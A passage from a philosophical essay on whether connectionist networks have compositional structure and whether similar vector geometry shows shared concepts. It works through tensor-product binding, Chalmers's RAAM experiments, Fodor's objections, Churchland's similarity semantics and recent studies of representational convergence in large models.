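This improves on the coffee example. JOHN is the same vector whether John loves or is loved, so the fillers no longer vary with context, and someone who can bind JOHN to the lover role and MARY to the loved role has everything needed to bind them the other way round. Werning describes the change as a move from weak to strong compositionality, which Smolensky made to answer Fodor's complaint that COFFEE vectors that vary with context cannot explain systematicity.

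Fodor and Pylyshyn had also asked how a network could represent two thoughts at once without mixing up the people in them. Tensor products do not automatically solve this problem. Adding the matrices for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" gives the same result as adding those for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary". Smolensky points out the same ambiguity in pairs of letters and suggests more specific roles. We could bind John to the role of being Mary's lover, using a role vector built from MARY. This role would not need its own unit, unlike the specialised-unit approach that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. Alternatively, we could treat each whole thought as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as being the first of two things that someone believes.

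The drawback is that the network must be large. With 100 filler units and 100 role units, it needs 10,000 binding units. If it then binds the result to another role represented by 100 units, it needs a million.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, developed in the early 1990s, keep every vector the same size by adding the matrix's entries together in a fixed pattern, an operation called circular convolution. With two units, we add the top-left entry to the bottom-right and the top-right to the bottom-left, so "John loves Mary" becomes (2.8, 0). Unbinding it with LOVER gives (1.68, 2.24), which is not JOHN but is closer in direction to JOHN than to MARY. A separate memory of all the known fillers can then replace this noisy vector with the closest filler. Two units are far too few for this to be reliable. "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 0.4), and unbinding it with LOVER gives (0.32,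 0.24), which is again closer to JOHN and therefore wrong. With hundreds of units and randomly chosen vectors, the errors mostly cancel, but the noise increases with every binding we add.

### Parts we can recover but cannot point to

In 1990, van Gelder gave philosophers a way to describe what these methods have in common. A system is concatenatively compositional if its complex representations have classical constituents, as written sentences do. It is functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures can build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from the whole. Every concatenative system is also functional, since we can find the words in a sentence by looking, but a functional system need not be concatenative.

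A code like the one the logician Kurt Gödel invented for formulas gives an example that doesn't involve a network. The code assigns 1 to John, 2 to loves and 3 to Mary, and uses these numbers, in word order, as powers of the first three primes. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Anyone can recover the words by factorising, although no digit of 2,250 stands for John. Van Gelder argued that functional compositionality is enough for the meanings of wholes to depend on the meanings of their parts. If he is right, the lack of classical constituents in activation patterns does not show that the patterns have no useful structure.

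Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that a network has to decode the whole before it can use the parts. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, grants that a network that worked this way would merely implement classical symbol processing. In an experiment first published in 1990, he tried to show that a network can use the parts without decoding the whole first.

Chalmers used a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network that Jordan Pollack had designed to compress structures of any depth into vectors of a fixed size. Chalmers's version had 39 input units, which held three vectors of 13 numbers each, followed by 13 hidden units and 39 output units. He trained the network to reproduce its input, which it can do only if the 13 hidden numbers preserve enough information to rebuild all three vectors. The first half of the network works as an encoder and the second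 half as a decoder. Since the hidden vector is the same size as each input vector, we can feed it back in as one of the three parts of a larger structure. The network can therefore compress a phrase such as "is loved" and then the sentence that contains it.

Chalmers used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passives ("Michael is loved by John"). With five possible words for each of the subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each type. The memory learned to encode and decode all 250. He then took 75 active sentences at random, with their passives, and trained a different network on their codes. This transformation network had 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units. It received the code for an active sentence and had to produce the code for the passive without decoding either into words.

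Chalmers tested the transformation network on the 50 active sentences he had held back. He passed each result to the decoder, which produced the correct passive sentence in all 50 cases. A network trained in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also made no mistakes. If the transformation network had only memorised its 75 training pairs, it should have done no better than chance on the 50 new sentences.

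The 50 test sentences were new to the transformation network, but not to the memory that encoded them, which had trained on the full set. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a later paper, notes that when Chalmers trained the memory on only a sample of the sentences, it handled new ones less well. The paper attributes this to the vectors he chose for individual words, and reports 100 per cent generalisation on his original sentences with different vectors. That removes much of the worry about the memory, but the test of the transformation was still limited. With 75 training sentences and five words per position, each word should have appeared about 15 times in each position. The network was never tested on a name that it had seen only as a subject, which would be a harder test of whether it had learned anything like a rule. Chalmers did not offer the network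 as a model of how people learn, since people can master the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

A set of lecture notes, *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, describes a less successful experiment on the same type of code. A network had to read all the words of an encoded sentence at once instead of unpacking them one by one. After about 7,200 training trials on 50 sentences, it got every word right in 81 per cent of another 50. When it made a mistake, it usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb, so it identified a word's grammatical type more reliably than the word itself. A classical system that stores whole symbols has no particular reason to make this kind of error.

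The earlier matrices, which involve no training, show how an operation might avoid unpacking. The operation replaces each row (x, y) with (0.96x + 0.28y, 0.28x − 0.96y). The rows of "John loves Mary" become (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), which is "Mary loves John". One layer of connections with fixed weights can do this, and it reverses the roles for any two fillers, including names the network has never represented. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) never appear. Smolensky had such operations in mind when he wrote that taking a structure apart should be a mathematical relation between patterns, not a step in a serial program.

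A classicist may reply that these weights carry out the rule "exchange the lover and the loved", so the network implements a classical rule. But the classical theory covers how outputs are produced as well as which outputs follow from which inputs. On that theory, symbols with physically real parts cause our behaviour, and a network that reverses the roles without ever producing a JOHN vector does not work that way. Chalmers's passive network is harder to judge, because he did not establish what its 13 hidden units were doing, and they might have separated out some of the words. His claim that it never extracts the parts is true of the procedure he set up, but the evidence about what happens inside the network is indirect.

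### Can a part that is not there be a cause?

Fodor and McLaughlin thought that Smolensky's constituents could not cause anything, however easily we can recover them. In a classical system, a JOHN symbol occurs whenever someone thinks that John loves Mary, and it can trigger a rule. When four binding units have the values 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.4, the vector (1, 1) need not occur anywhere. A mathematician could calculate it, but the calculation is not an event in the network. Something that does not occur cannot have effects, so mental processes cannot be sensitive to it.

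One can press the objection further, because there are endless ways to break up a vector. If we took the roles to be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for "John loves Mary" would contain the fillers (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4), which are neither JOHN nor MARY. Why should we say the matrix is made of JOHN and MARY rather than these?

The answer plausibly depends on what the rest of the network does with the matrix. We can divide a ferry's velocity into components in as many ways as we like, but the time it takes to cross a river depends only on its speed perpendicular to the banks. Similarly, a later layer with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 responds to whoever fills the lover role and ignores the other filler. That layer therefore uses the component JOHN, while no part of the network uses the component (1.4, −0.2).

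Smolensky's own answer, from 1995, conceded more. He agreed that constituents such as JOHN are not causes, in the sense that no process in the network operates on them. The causes are the activity levels of individual units and the weights between them. But he held that constituents still explain behaviour, because we cannot explain why a network with those weights behaves systematically unless we describe its vectors as combinations of fillers and roles.

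Fodor rejected this in 1997, arguing that if thoughts are systematic because they have parts, those parts must be in the head and have effects there. Smolensky can match each vector with a structured description that contains JOHN and MARY, but those are parts of the description, and the match does not mean the vector has parts.

Fodor still needs an argument that systematicity requires the parts to be present. Werning found this gap in Fodor's case, and it is hard to see how Fodor could close it. When the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for "John loves Mary" has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its left-hand column is JOHN and its right-hand column is MARY. Each filler has its own units, which gives Fodor the separate parts he asks for. Changing only the directions of the role vectors produces the matrix in the worked case. Smolensky points out that in a linear network, where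 each unit's activity is exactly the weighted sum of its inputs, such a change makes no difference to behaviour if we adjust the weights to match. The two networks are therefore equally systematic, even if JOHN causes the output of one and nothing corresponding to JOHN causes the output of the other.

Fodor could answer, correctly, that the two networks have different mechanisms even if they do the same thing. If we destroy the two units in the left-hand column, the first network loses the lover and keeps the loved, whereas losing any two units of the second may distort both. The equivalence also breaks down when the units are nonlinear, as they are in most trained networks. But Fodor needs the mechanism to matter to systematicity, and the example suggests that it does not. Systematicity depends on whether a change to one filler has the right effects whatever fills the other role, which an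 experimenter can test. Adding a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (−1.2, −1.6) to "John loves Mary" replaces John with Mary in the lover role and leaves the loved role alone, so every later layer should now respond as it does to the thought that Mary loves herself. If it does, there seems little reason to deny that the network is sensitive to who the lover is, or to give up the word "cause" as Smolensky did.

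A reviewer of Fodor and McLaughlin's 1990 paper asked whether Smolensky could build mechanisms that respond to the hidden constituents without making them explicit, which is roughly what Chalmers went on to do. Fodor and McLaughlin answered with their demand for a law. Chalmers calls this a red herring. A human brain wired slightly differently might also stop being systematic, but nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. The right question is whether a brain or network of the relevant type would still turn out systematic if it had developed in different surroundings. To answer that, connectionists have to find a property that makes networks systematic and then explain how a developing mind acquires it. Chalmers thought they had done the first and barely started on the second.

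Tensor products have much the same standing here as the classical assumption about noun phrases. A designer could build a network that binds JOHN only to the lover role, but if one binding rule covers every filler and every role, the designer doesn't need to provide for each name separately.

### Does similarity survive combination?

Fodor and Lepore meant their schemas S2 and S3 to show that composition preserves sameness of meaning but not similarity. Adding vectors can preserve the similarity between two speakers' meanings, and we can now calculate whether binding does too.

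Let f and g be two filler vectors, such as your JOHN and mine, and let r be a role vector. The difference between the two bindings is

f ⊗ r − g ⊗ r = (f − g) ⊗ r,

where ⊗ stands for the tensor product. The length of a tensor product is the length of one vector times the length of the other. So the distance between the two bindings is the distance between f and g multiplied by the length of r. If the role vectors have a length of 1, binding does not change the distance at all.

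Suppose that your JOHN is (1, 1), mine is (1.1, 0.9), and we agree about everything else. The distance between our JOHNs is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. My matrix for "John loves Mary" has the rows (1.46, 0.28) and (−0.26, 1.32). It differs from yours by 0.06 and 0.08 in each row, so the distance between our matrices, calculated the same way, is also about 0.14.

When we differ about several fillers, the differences add up slowly. If the roles lie at right angles, the squared distance between our thoughts is the sum of the squared distances between our fillers. If our vectors differ by 0.1 for each of 25 words, our vectors for the whole sentence are 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 apart. Replacing JOHN with MARY in a single role moves a thought by 2, so your version of a long sentence can be much closer to mine than to a sentence that differs from it in one name. Binding also separates "John loves Mary"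 from "Mary loves John" by about 2.83, whereas simple addition would give them the same vector.

The calculation works even if we do not share axes. Suppose that one rotation turns all your filler vectors into mine, and a different rotation turns all your role vectors into mine. The numbers in our matrices may then look nothing alike, but my thoughts are the same distances from one another as yours are. Churchland's proposal to compare concepts by their distances from one another therefore extends to whole thoughts. It also yields the finite translation manual that Fodor and Lepore thought a similarity theorist could not have. Once we have paired your fillers and roles with mine, the binding rule pairs all the thoughts we can build from them.

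This result depends on the rule for combining constituents. Circular convolution preserves distances only approximately, and a recursive auto-associative memory does not guarantee that they are preserved, because its units are nonlinear and training may move the vectors for two similar sentences apart. The result also assumes that each filler has the same vector on every occasion. If my vector for COFFEE changes when the coffee is in a glass instead of a cup, the distance between your thought and mine depends on the context as well as on our concepts. It is therefore hard for one network to have the full benefit of both the context-dependent constituents in Smolensky's coffee example and the exact algebra of his tensor products.

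The algebra also concerns vectors, and two nearby vectors have similar meanings only if position fixes meaning. Werning's example is the idiom "red herring", whose meaning does not come from its words. A network could still bind RED to HERRING and produce a vector that its parts completely determine. The binding rule fixes the form of the whole, but we need a theory of content to conclude that it also fixes the content.

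The gap is clearest with truth. Suppose that John has a twin, Jack, and that JACK lies close to JOHN. "John loves Mary" and "Jack loves Mary" are then close together, but one may be true and the other false. Nothing in the matrix makes (0.6, 0.8) the role of the lover rather than of someone who hates or employs Mary. We supplied those labels, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn said we supply the labels on the nodes of a simple network. An atomist could fill the gap by giving JOHN, MARY and LOVES causal links to a man, a woman and a relation. The binding would then determine who has to love whom for the thought to be true. Tensor products fit this theory very well, but positions in the space would no longer determine content, as Churchland wanted them to.

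In 1988, Smolensky suggested a different source for truth. A system's internal states, he proposed, represent its surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals. If the goal is prediction, a state is accurate insofar as it leads to correct predictions. This ties content to the world without a separate causal link for each concept. But he added that when a system fails to meet its goals, we cannot in general trace the failure to any particular state, because each state is part of a large causal system. A network that predicts John's behaviour badly may misrepresent whether he loves Mary or what lovers do, and on this account there may be no fact about which of the two it misrepresents.

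## Does matching geometry show matching meaning?

Laakso and Cottrell's measure compares the distances between activation vectors within one network to those within another. Churchland thought it decisively answered the argument from dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that it addressed a different question from the one they had raised.

Fodor and Lepore had asked how people can have similar concepts if their spaces have different semantic dimensions. Churchland claimed that the measure could show two networks to be similar despite differences in their connections, sensory inputs and neural dimensions. Fodor and Lepore think he confused semantic spaces with neural ones, and they see signs of this in his drawings. The axes of his face space stand for properties of faces, but the axes of a similar-looking cube for NETtalk stand for neurons. A position on a semantic axis corresponds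 to a belief that helps make up a concept, such as the belief that dogs are tame, whereas a position on a neural axis is only the strength of one cell's response.

Fodor and Lepore argue that a measure that works for networks of different sizes can show at most when two brains are in similar states. They compare this with asking how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which is an interesting question but has nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland needs a further premise to get from similar brain states to similar meanings, and physicalism does not supply it. A physicalist may hold that two brains in exactly the same state have the same thoughts, but this implies nothing about brains of different sizes whose states merely correspond under some mapping.

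Part of this complaint does not apply to the theory Churchland held by 1998. He no longer located concepts by their axes, so it does not matter that the axes are neural. The missing premise, that relative position and causal relations fix content, is the theory itself. But Fodor and Lepore can still ask why anyone should believe it. To test it, we need cases where we know independently whether two representations have the same meaning, so that we can check whether comparing their geometry gives the same result. Fodor and Lepore offer two imaginary cases in which they think it does not.

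### Animate rocks and the flight response

Suppose that I rank things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light, and that my concept ROCK is a region in a space with these three axes. Your ROCK has the same position on these axes, but your space also has an axis for animacy, on which you place rocks well above turtles, and one for abstractness, on which you place them level with the natural numbers. Fodor and Lepore doubt that our concepts of a rock are similar. They raise the same doubt about Homer's concept of water and ours. Homer knew that water is wet and drinkable, but our concept belongs to a theory with many dimensions that his lacked.

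The example works against a method that fits the smaller space inside the larger one and ignores the remaining axes, which is how Fodor and Lepore understood Churchland's proposal. Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses every axis of both spaces. Suppose my space places ROCK at (0.9, 0.8) for hardness and weight, BRICK at (0.9, 0.6) and CAT at (0.1, 0.6), with all three at the same point between black and white. Two other people's spaces have the same values plus an axis for animacy, on which both place BRICK at 0 and CAT at 1. One person has the ordinary view of rocks and places ROCK at 0, while the other is an animist and places it at 0.9.

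| Distance | My space | Ordinary view | Animist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCK to BRICK | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| ROCK to CAT | 0.82 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| BRICK to CAT | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Correlation with my distances | 1 | Almost 1 | 0.29 |

I match the person with the ordinary view almost perfectly, even though that person has an axis I lack, and I match the animist less closely. Fodor and Lepore's example requires both results, so it does not count against a measure based on distances among many points.

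A measure of matching geometry can mislead. Fodor and Lepore call the conditions for having the same concept non-monotonic, meaning that adding dimensions can undo a match. An experimenter who records from only part of a brain may therefore find a match that a fuller recording would undo. The figure of 0.29 also does not settle whether the animist has a different concept of a rock or the usual concept and a strange belief. Fodor would say that the animist has the usual concept, just as Bishop Berkeley had the usual concept of a chair.

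In the other example, a certain state of a group of neurons makes an animal flee. Suppose we put these neurons into a larger brain and keep their connections to one another. The state might no longer cause flight, or do anything at all, because its effects depend on the other neurons. Fodor and Lepore conclude that we cannot even determine when two brains are in the same kind of state by fitting one space inside another.

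We can adapt the example to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, although it does not fit one space inside another. Suppose two animals have vectors for predators, food and mates at exactly the same distances from one another, and the same things cause those vectors in both. The predator vector makes one animal flee and the other approach. The measure still gives them a perfect score. If what a state makes an animal do is part of what the state means, the measure is incomplete, and Churchland would have to add a condition about behaviour. Atomists would not need that condition, because they think the vector's link to predators fixes its content whatever the animal does.

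There is some evidence that representations with similar geometry are also functionally similar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as functionally similar if the ratio of their accuracies is above 0.95. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of functional similarity also approached 1, but representations with low representational similarity were often functionally similar too. A close match in geometry is therefore a good sign that the same information is available to both systems, although the two animals show that the systems may still use it differently.

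### Can people with different histories match?

The animist's space differs from mine because he has different beliefs. Most people's beliefs differ in more ordinary ways. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) argued that Laakso and Cottrell's results do not help Churchland deal with these ordinary differences, because Laakso and Cottrell's networks had all learnt from the same colour samples.

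The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the concept of a grandmother. You and I know different things about our grandmothers' names, appearance, ages and characters. According to the encyclopedia, if everything we know helps to fix the concept's position, the measured similarity between our concepts is guaranteed to be very low.

"Guaranteed" is too strong. Suppose that my grandmother was a nurse and yours was a pilot, and that our concepts lie at these invented distances from five others:

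| Distance from GRANDMOTHER to | MOTHER | AUNT | NURSE | PILOT | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In my space | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| In yours | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.65, but it falls to −0.5 if we leave out CHAIR. We agree that grandmothers are nothing like chairs, and the score depends heavily on whether that agreement counts. The geometry does not determine which comparisons to include, so the problem of collateral information remains in how we choose them. Averaging over hundreds of concepts would only hide the difficulty, because two people could have very similar layouts overall and still disagree about grandmothers.

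The example also conflates the concept of a grandmother with the concept of one's own grandmother, which nobody expects other people to share. Churchland could say that the general concept is a prototype, an average over all the grandmothers a person has met or heard about, so one woman's career has little effect on it. This reply works only if people have encountered enough grandmothers, and a similar enough range of them.

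Calvo Garzón considered how the range of training examples affects a network in his 1999 thesis. He described a small network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 possible pairs. Five well-spread pairs are enough to teach it the rule, such as 0.1 with 0.2 and each of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 paired with itself. He called this an inductively robust training set. An inductively weak set has more examples but covers the range badly. His had 14 pairs, most with sums between 0.2 and 0.4. He compared the robust set to a dog breeder's experience and the weak set to that of someone who has met few dogs but can tell them from other animals just as well. He predicted, without basing this on a simulation, that networks trained on these different kinds of set would have hidden layers that correlated poorly.

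The adding network does not clearly support the prediction. One network might copy the two inputs onto its two hidden units, while another might put their sum on one hidden unit and leave the other at 0. The copying network places (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) about 0.71 apart, while the summing network places them at the same point. Both add perfectly, so neither makes any errors on the robust set or the weak one. The training examples therefore cannot explain why a network ends up with one of these layouts and not the other. Two networks might match or differ whether or not they share a training history, and the only way to find out is to measure both on the same test items.

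### What a perfect match leaves open

Even a perfect score may not tell us which concept is which. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe a code for direction that makes this easy to see. It has four neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away from it. If the four preferred directions lie midway between the compass points, each compass point activates two neurons equally:

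| Direction | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| East | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| North | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| West | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| South | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

Neighbouring compass points are 1 apart and opposite ones are about 1.41 apart. If we relabel the vectors so that "east" becomes "north", "north" becomes "west", and so on round the compass, every distance stays the same, and the correlation between the original layout and the relabelled one is 1. We therefore can't use distances alone to tell a good navigator from someone whose sense of direction is a quarter-turn out. Eight of the 24 ways to assign the four labels to the four points preserve every distance.

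Churchland replies that real conceptual spaces are irregular. If we add SUNRISE very close to EAST, and SNOW slightly further from NORTH, only the correct pairing fits.

Calvo Garzón's thesis describes an ambiguity that remains even when the shapes are irregular. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since one is never present without the other. Calvo Garzón imagined a network like Elman's that learns the sentences of this language, and others that learn rival English translations of them. The standard translation uses "rabbit" for "gavagai". A perverse one replaces every animal with a large part of it, so "gavagai" becomes "99 per cent undetached rabbit part". A hybrid refers to parts of rabbits but to whole cats. He argued that the hybrid would not match the original language, because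 "white" would relate differently to rabbits than to cats. But the standard and perverse translations would match it equally well, because each treats all animals alike.

In reply, Churchland suggested privately that the perverse network's sentences would trace paths with extra kinks, since the network has to learn words for percentages and parts. Calvo Garzón answered that English has those words anyway, so a network that learnt the whole language would need them under either translation. He had not yet trained the networks when he wrote this. Even if he is right, his argument does little to support atomism. Whenever a rabbit causes someone to think GAVAGAI, 99 per cent of a rabbit does too, and a causal link does not obviously favour one over the other.

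Causal links do much better with the compass. We can tell which vector stands for north by turning the animal to face north and seeing which one occurs. Laakso and Cottrell similarly label each point by the stimulus that produced it. An atomist will say that this concedes the argument, because the label already specifies what the point represents, and the distances add only information about how the thinker groups it with other things.

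Recent theories of representation mostly treat the causal link as essential. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that a state refers to something only if it carries information about it, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and has a suitable history of selection. A vector's position among other vectors is not one of these conditions. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, are more sympathetic to Churchland, since they think that content depends on structural similarity between a representation and what it represents. But they think a mechanism must also exploit this similarity by referring to a target, identifying the target's characteristics and checking the information for consistency. One of their examples is a program that reads typewritten text and uses the rest of a word to guess an illegible letter.

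These theories concern what a representation is about. Fodor and Lepore's challenge was about whether two people share a concept, and geometry might help with that even if it cannot show what the concept is about. If your vectors and mine are linked to the world in the same general way, and only one way of pairing them makes their distances agree, that pairing is good evidence that we share concepts. The evidence is stronger if we can find the pairing without labels.

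### What large models have in common

Calvo Garzón's prediction was about toy networks with slightly different training sets. Language and vision models differ far more, since most large language models have learnt only from text and many vision models only from pictures. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that such models nevertheless become more alike as they become more capable, and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

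To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one a set of pictures and the other the matching captions. A popular measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each picture, we find the *k* pictures whose vectors lie closest to it in the vision model. We then find the *k* captions closest to its caption in the language model, and count how many of these neighbours are the same. The measure is the average proportion that they share:

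overlap = (1/*n*) × Σ |*Vₖ*(*i*) ∩ *Lₖ*(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of picture–caption pairs, *Vₖ*(*i*) and *Lₖ*(*i*) are the sets of neighbours of item *i* in the vision and language models, and the vertical bars count the neighbours common to both sets. The score runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is just under 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 pairs.

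This measure requires less agreement than Churchland's theory does. Suppose one model places six items on a line, with DOG at 0, WOLF at 1, ROSE at 5, TULIP at 6, CAR at 20 and LORRY at 21. Another model swaps the flowers and the vehicles, so CAR is at 5, LORRY at 6, ROSE at 20 and TULIP at 21. With *k* = 1, the overlap is perfect, because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. But the first model places dogs closer to roses than to cars, and the second does the opposite. If we average each pair of items into a prototype, the distances between the three prototypes correlate at −0.93 across the two models.

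Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is more like Laakso and Cottrell's measure. It compares the two models' complete tables of similarities, so it includes distant items as well as neighbours. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about agreement across the whole space. Scores on both types of measure seemed to rise with the models' ability.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of this rise was an artefact. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and with a fixed number of test items, more dimensions raise the CKA score even when two models have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With several hundred comparisons, the best score is likely to be high by chance.

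Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold at roughly the level that 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is 0 if the real score is below the threshold, and otherwise

(real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

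A real score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3, for example, becomes about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. For each measure, they calculated how closely the scores followed the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear version) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
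| Procrustes distance, another measure of the whole layout | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

A figure of 0.85 here means that better language models tended to share more neighbours with the vision models, not that the models shared 85 per cent of their neighbours. The distances between neighbours did not match across the models. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video, although only the larger video models showed the trend. They propose that models converge on "who is near whom" and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

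If they are right, Calvo Garzón's prediction was half right. Very different training histories do not prevent two systems from agreeing about neighbours, but they may prevent agreement about distances. (The test of different histories is imperfect because two of the five vision families, CLIP and a fine-tuned version of it, learnt from pictures with captions.) Churchland needs the distances to match. If he held instead that a concept's content depends only on its nearest neighbours, then, as the six items on a line show, two people could share the concept DOG while disagreeing completely about whether dogs are more like roses or cars.

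It is too early to conclude that distances do not converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Overlap looks at small regions and records only which items are neighbours, whereas CKA looks at the whole space and depends on how similar the items are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the rise in CKA, so convergence across the whole space remains an open question. Even the uncorrected evidence is disputed. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), it showed a link between ability and similarity only for neighbour overlap.

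*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison with far larger collections, one of them containing 15 million items, and finds that the models agree less about nearest neighbours. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a dog on a beach because only one other item shows anything similar. With millions of items, each model finds a better match, but often a different one. The paper takes this as a sign that the models share only a coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the drop is at least partly due to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours out of a thousand are the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, while ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001 per cent, which is a much harder test.

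For Churchland, both readings matter. Coarse agreement would be enough to show that two systems have a concept of a dog rather than a lorry, but not whether that concept is SPANIEL or SETTER, and people do share concepts this specific.

### Matching without labels

All these measures require captions and pictures to be matched in advance. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did without matched examples in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. A text embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a passage of text, usually so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. They trained a system to translate embeddings from one model's space into another's, using different texts for each model and without access to the models themselves. The system learnt to map both sets of embeddings into a common space, and from there into either original space.

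The translations had high cosine similarity to the correct vectors, even for models that differed in architecture, size and training data. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

This is the best support so far for Churchland's claim that irregular shapes fit together in only one way. Raizada and Connolly had already matched brain scans without labels, but they had only eight categories and could try every pairing. That is impossible with thousands of texts, so a translation system can succeed only if the layouts themselves contain enough information to guide it. Fodor and Lepore had said that nobody had the slightest idea how to measure similarity between minds with different beliefs. A method that finds a text's counterpart without information about what the text means in either model comes reasonably close to such a measure.

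The method's success does not show that the distances in the two spaces were the same to begin with, as Churchland's criterion requires, because the method learns its translation, and a learnt mapping may stretch and bend a space as well as rotate it. The models also learnt from human writing, so their layouts may match because they reflect the same regularities in how people use words. The match would then be good evidence that word use has a stable geometry, but weaker evidence that creatures with different senses and different lives would arrive at the same geometry independently.

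We also cannot learn from the translation what either vector is about. Someone who found two libraries in an unknown script might match every book in one to its counterpart in the other and still be unable to read any of them. Fodor would say the missing fact is a link to the world, and Churchland can agree, because his theory includes causal relations.

### Similar layouts from different features

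A more direct threat to Churchland would be two systems whose layouts match although they respond to different things. In an invented case, one network recognises animals by body shape and another by background. We test both on photographs of a cow in a field, a horse in a meadow and a fish in the sea. Cows and horses have similar shapes, and fields look like meadows, while the fish and the sea are unlike the others. The two networks may therefore produce exactly the same distances between the photographs, although one represents cows and the other represents fields.

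Neuroscientists call comparing systems by their tables of distances or similarities *representational similarity analysis*. Several researchers have warned that it can mislead, because a match in representations may not reflect a match in computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) cites Dujmović and colleagues (2023) among them and adds an experiment, in which simple networks each learnt to report two features of their input, some easier to compute than others. Ideally, networks that had learnt the same pair of features would look most alike, followed by those with one feature in common. The actual scores departed substantially from this pattern because the networks did not represent all their features equally strongly. The analysis was partly measuring which features dominated the vectors rather than which ones the networks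 could report.

A better set of photographs would easily separate the cow from the field. One network would place a cow standing in the sea near the other cow, while the second would place it near the fish. Churchland can therefore say that the layouts only seemed to match because we had tested too few cases. This is a good reply, but it makes his theory depend on a suitable range of stimuli. It also brings him closer to Fodor, who would tell the two networks apart by asking what would trigger the vector if cows and fields appeared separately.

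*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the work on large models. It argues that without a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, we may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. It connects this problem to the atomist's own difficulty in saying whether DOG means "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk", and suggests that researchers should look at what the models do in tasks as well as how their vectors are arranged.

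Another objection is that infinitely many sets of vectors produce the same table of distances. *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) concludes that the table reveals very little about the form of a neural representation, because rotating or shifting all the vectors leaves it unchanged. This is a fair objection for neuroscientists who want to know what individual cells do, but it is not a problem for Churchland, who wants two people to be able to share a concept even if no neuron in one responds like any neuron in the other.

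Systems that do the same thing with different layouts are a bigger problem for him, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that this can happen with their compass. If we turn all four neurons' preferred directions by 45 degrees, so that they coincide with the compass points, each point activates only one neuron. East becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), north becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and every compass point is now 1.41 from every other. North, which was closer to east than to south in the earlier code, is now equally far from both. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation cannot compare the two codes on these four points, because it is undefined when all the distances in a list are equal. Yet a later layer with suitable weights can recover the exact direction from either code, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the two codes are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike.

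If position fixes meaning, an animal with one code has a different concept of north from an animal with the other, even though both always know which way they are facing. Churchland could accept this and call it a difference in how they think of north. But continued training can also make such codes drift, changing the layout while the network keeps doing the same job, and it is hard to believe that its concept of north changes too. A better answer might be to compare more than four directions, although the two codes still differ then. Another might be to count only the distances that a later layer uses. This second suggestion would also help with the flight response, because it ties content to what the rest of the system does. It would also mean that even a complete table of distances could not settle by itself whether two systems share a concept.

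### Results that would favour each side

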